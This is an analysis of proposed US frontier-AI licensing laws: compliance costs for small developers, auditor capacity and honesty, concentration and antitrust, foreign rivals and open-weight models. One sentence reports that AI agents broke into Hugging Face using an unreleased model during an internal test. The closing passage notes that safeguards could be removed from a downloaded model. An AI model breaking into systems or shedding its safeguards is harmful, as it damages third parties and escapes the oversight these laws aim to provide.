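Many compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies. If audits and reporting cost $10 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion pays 0.02% of it, while one with $50 million pays 20%. Penalties can also fall harder on small developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty for a single violation would equal the small developer's annual revenue after 50 days and the large developer's after about 137 years. A court could set a lower penalty for the small company, but its investors would have to allow for the maximum.

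Liability rules tend to favour small companies, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. A new developer with few assets therefore has little to lose under the SAFE AI Act's liability rules unless it also has to buy insurance.

State laws add to the fixed costs. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stricter state laws. Leaving those laws in force protects residents of those states, but a developer may have to prove its safety several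 times in different ways.

Lawmakers can use a size threshold to exempt small companies. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before.

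Revenue thresholds make entry easier, but they measure how well a model sells rather than how dangerous it is. A company could train the most capable model in the world and remain outside the Kill Switch Act until it had sold the model for a year. The Act would also not cover models that a developer keeps to itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used an unreleased model during an internal test, so the bill that followed the attack might not have covered that model.

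Licensing delays cost a new company more than an established one. Suppose a model sells well for six months before something better replaces it. A 30-day delay costs the developer a sixth of those sales, and a 90-day delay costs half. An established developer can keep selling its previous model in the meantime, but a newcomer that spends $100 million a month and has nothing else to sell needs another $300 million to survive a 90-day delay.

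Discretion over approvals can deter investment in much the same way. If investors must spend $5 billion on a model that will be worth $6 billion if approved and nothing if refused, they will go ahead only if they think the chance of approval is above 83%. Publishing clear standards can raise that chance without weakening them. The SAFE AI Act would leave time to write such standards, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues think this delay is far too long given the pace of AI.

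### Too few auditors

A shortage of people who can test models could limit the number of developers even if the law did not. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Suppose CAISI has three teams and each takes four weeks to test a model, so that together they can test 39 models a year. If every developer releases six models a year, the teams can handle six developers. A seventh would bring the total to 42 models, and the queue would grow until CAISI hired more staff, shortened its tests or let some models through untested.

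Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This would create the first large demand for auditors, with all the developers looking for them at once. The large developers can pay more, and several already had evaluators working inside them.

The FRONTIER Act would expand the supply of auditors by licensing private ones, called independent verification organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* predicts that competition will make them quick and competent, because developers will avoid auditors known for delays and the Commerce Department can revoke the licences of those that do biased or shoddy work. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the government can't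 run the tests itself because suitable tests don't exist yet.

Competition between auditors looks less attractive when there are few developers. In the earlier example of auditors tempted to pass an unsafe client, two auditors sharing ten developers stayed honest. With five developers, each auditor has two and a half clients on average and expects to lose half a client whether it lies or not, so it no longer gains by being honest. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly suggests that with about five laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch.

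The FRONTIER Act requires rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding. But the office that would write these rules and license the auditors is established only by one line in the bill's definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. If the office were slow to license auditors, developers would have to wait, and established developers would be best able to do so.

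### Concentration, politics and antitrust

People who agree that frontier AI is dangerous disagree about whether a concentrated industry increases the danger. The economic argument for concentration is that a profitable company with a secure lead can slow down. Anthropic's announcements on 30 November show roughly how much a company will slow down when it has close rivals. It had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period for everybody that would be four to six times as long.

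Different views of how much delay is needed may explain part of that gap, but the race models also predict a longer delay when it applies to every rival. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that shared standards are needed so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. Schiff made a similar argument in October, saying that the industry's collective action problem was too great for it to regulate itself.

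Opponents of concentration also worry about how a powerful company could use its position. Sanders objects that AI gives a handful of companies far too much power. Licensing can make this worse by protecting those companies from new rivals, and it can also give the government power over them. Conner describes a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested, or who gives his own party early access before an election. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders could not easily detect them while the framework remains secret.

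Having more developers only partly limits this kind of abuse. If the government favours one company, customers can still turn to others, but an official who can refuse every release has power over all the companies. Conner therefore asks for limits on the official, including mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule decisions. A law with those safeguards would also make entry less risky for a company without political connections.

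Several developers could avoid a race by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law restricts such agreements. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from unreasonably restraining trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks like an agreement to sell less. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

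Antitrust law treats some kinds of cooperation more leniently than others. Companies can share a method for detecting deception, or warn one another about an attack, without limiting what they sell. The law also allows them to lobby together for legislation that limits them all. The planned standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face less legal risk if it published tests than if it agreed on release dates. It would attract more suspicion if it set standards that only its three founders could meet, especially if a regulator then made those standards a condition of every licence.

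A statutory limit on the speed of AI development avoids most of this difficulty, because a company that obeys the law has not made an agreement with its competitors. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities would work this way. In Gan's model, an enforceable common limit removed the race as a reason to license fewer developers, so the power to set one could affect the right number of licences more than any licensing provision in the other bills. The limit would have to bind every developer close to the frontier, including those abroad.

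### Developers a national licence does not reach

An American regulator can refuse licences to developers in the United States but not to those in China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) warned that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models.

Foreign developers also limit how much domestic licensing can reduce risk. Suppose three American and two foreign developers each have an independent 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe that would harm Americans. The total annual risk is 4.9%. Withdrawing two of the three American licences reduces it only to 3.0%, because the two foreign developers remain. In the race models, most of the added danger came from going from one developer to two. If a foreign rival is close behind, a government that licenses a single company still leaves at least two developers racing.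 If no foreign rival is close, the sole licensee is much more like the monopolist in the models.

Export controls on models, such as those on Mythos and Fable, restrict who can use American AI but do little to stop a foreign company from building its own. Controls on chips can do more. In November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues also report that by May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. If Congress banned the most advanced chips permanently, as one bill proposes, fewer Chinese companies might stay near the frontier. But the ban could also encourage China to make its own chips, so its long-term effect on the number of rivals is uncertain.

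Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are also a problem for domestic licensing. Users can run Amazon's Ergo on their own computers, modify it and build it into commercial products. A licence could require Amazon to test the model before release, but withdrawing the licence later would not remove copies that users had already downloaded.

Ergo may not count as a frontier model under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Only 55 billion of its parameters are active for each token, the short piece of text a model processes at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Further training after the first run would add to Ergo's total,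 but it could well still be below the threshold.

Models above the threshold create the opposite difficulty. The July text counts the computing used for the original training run and any later modifications. If that makes everyone who modifies such a model a frontier developer, a licensing authority could face thousands of applicants, most of them small companies that changed very little. If it doesn't, a company could remove a downloaded model's safeguards without becoming a frontier developer.
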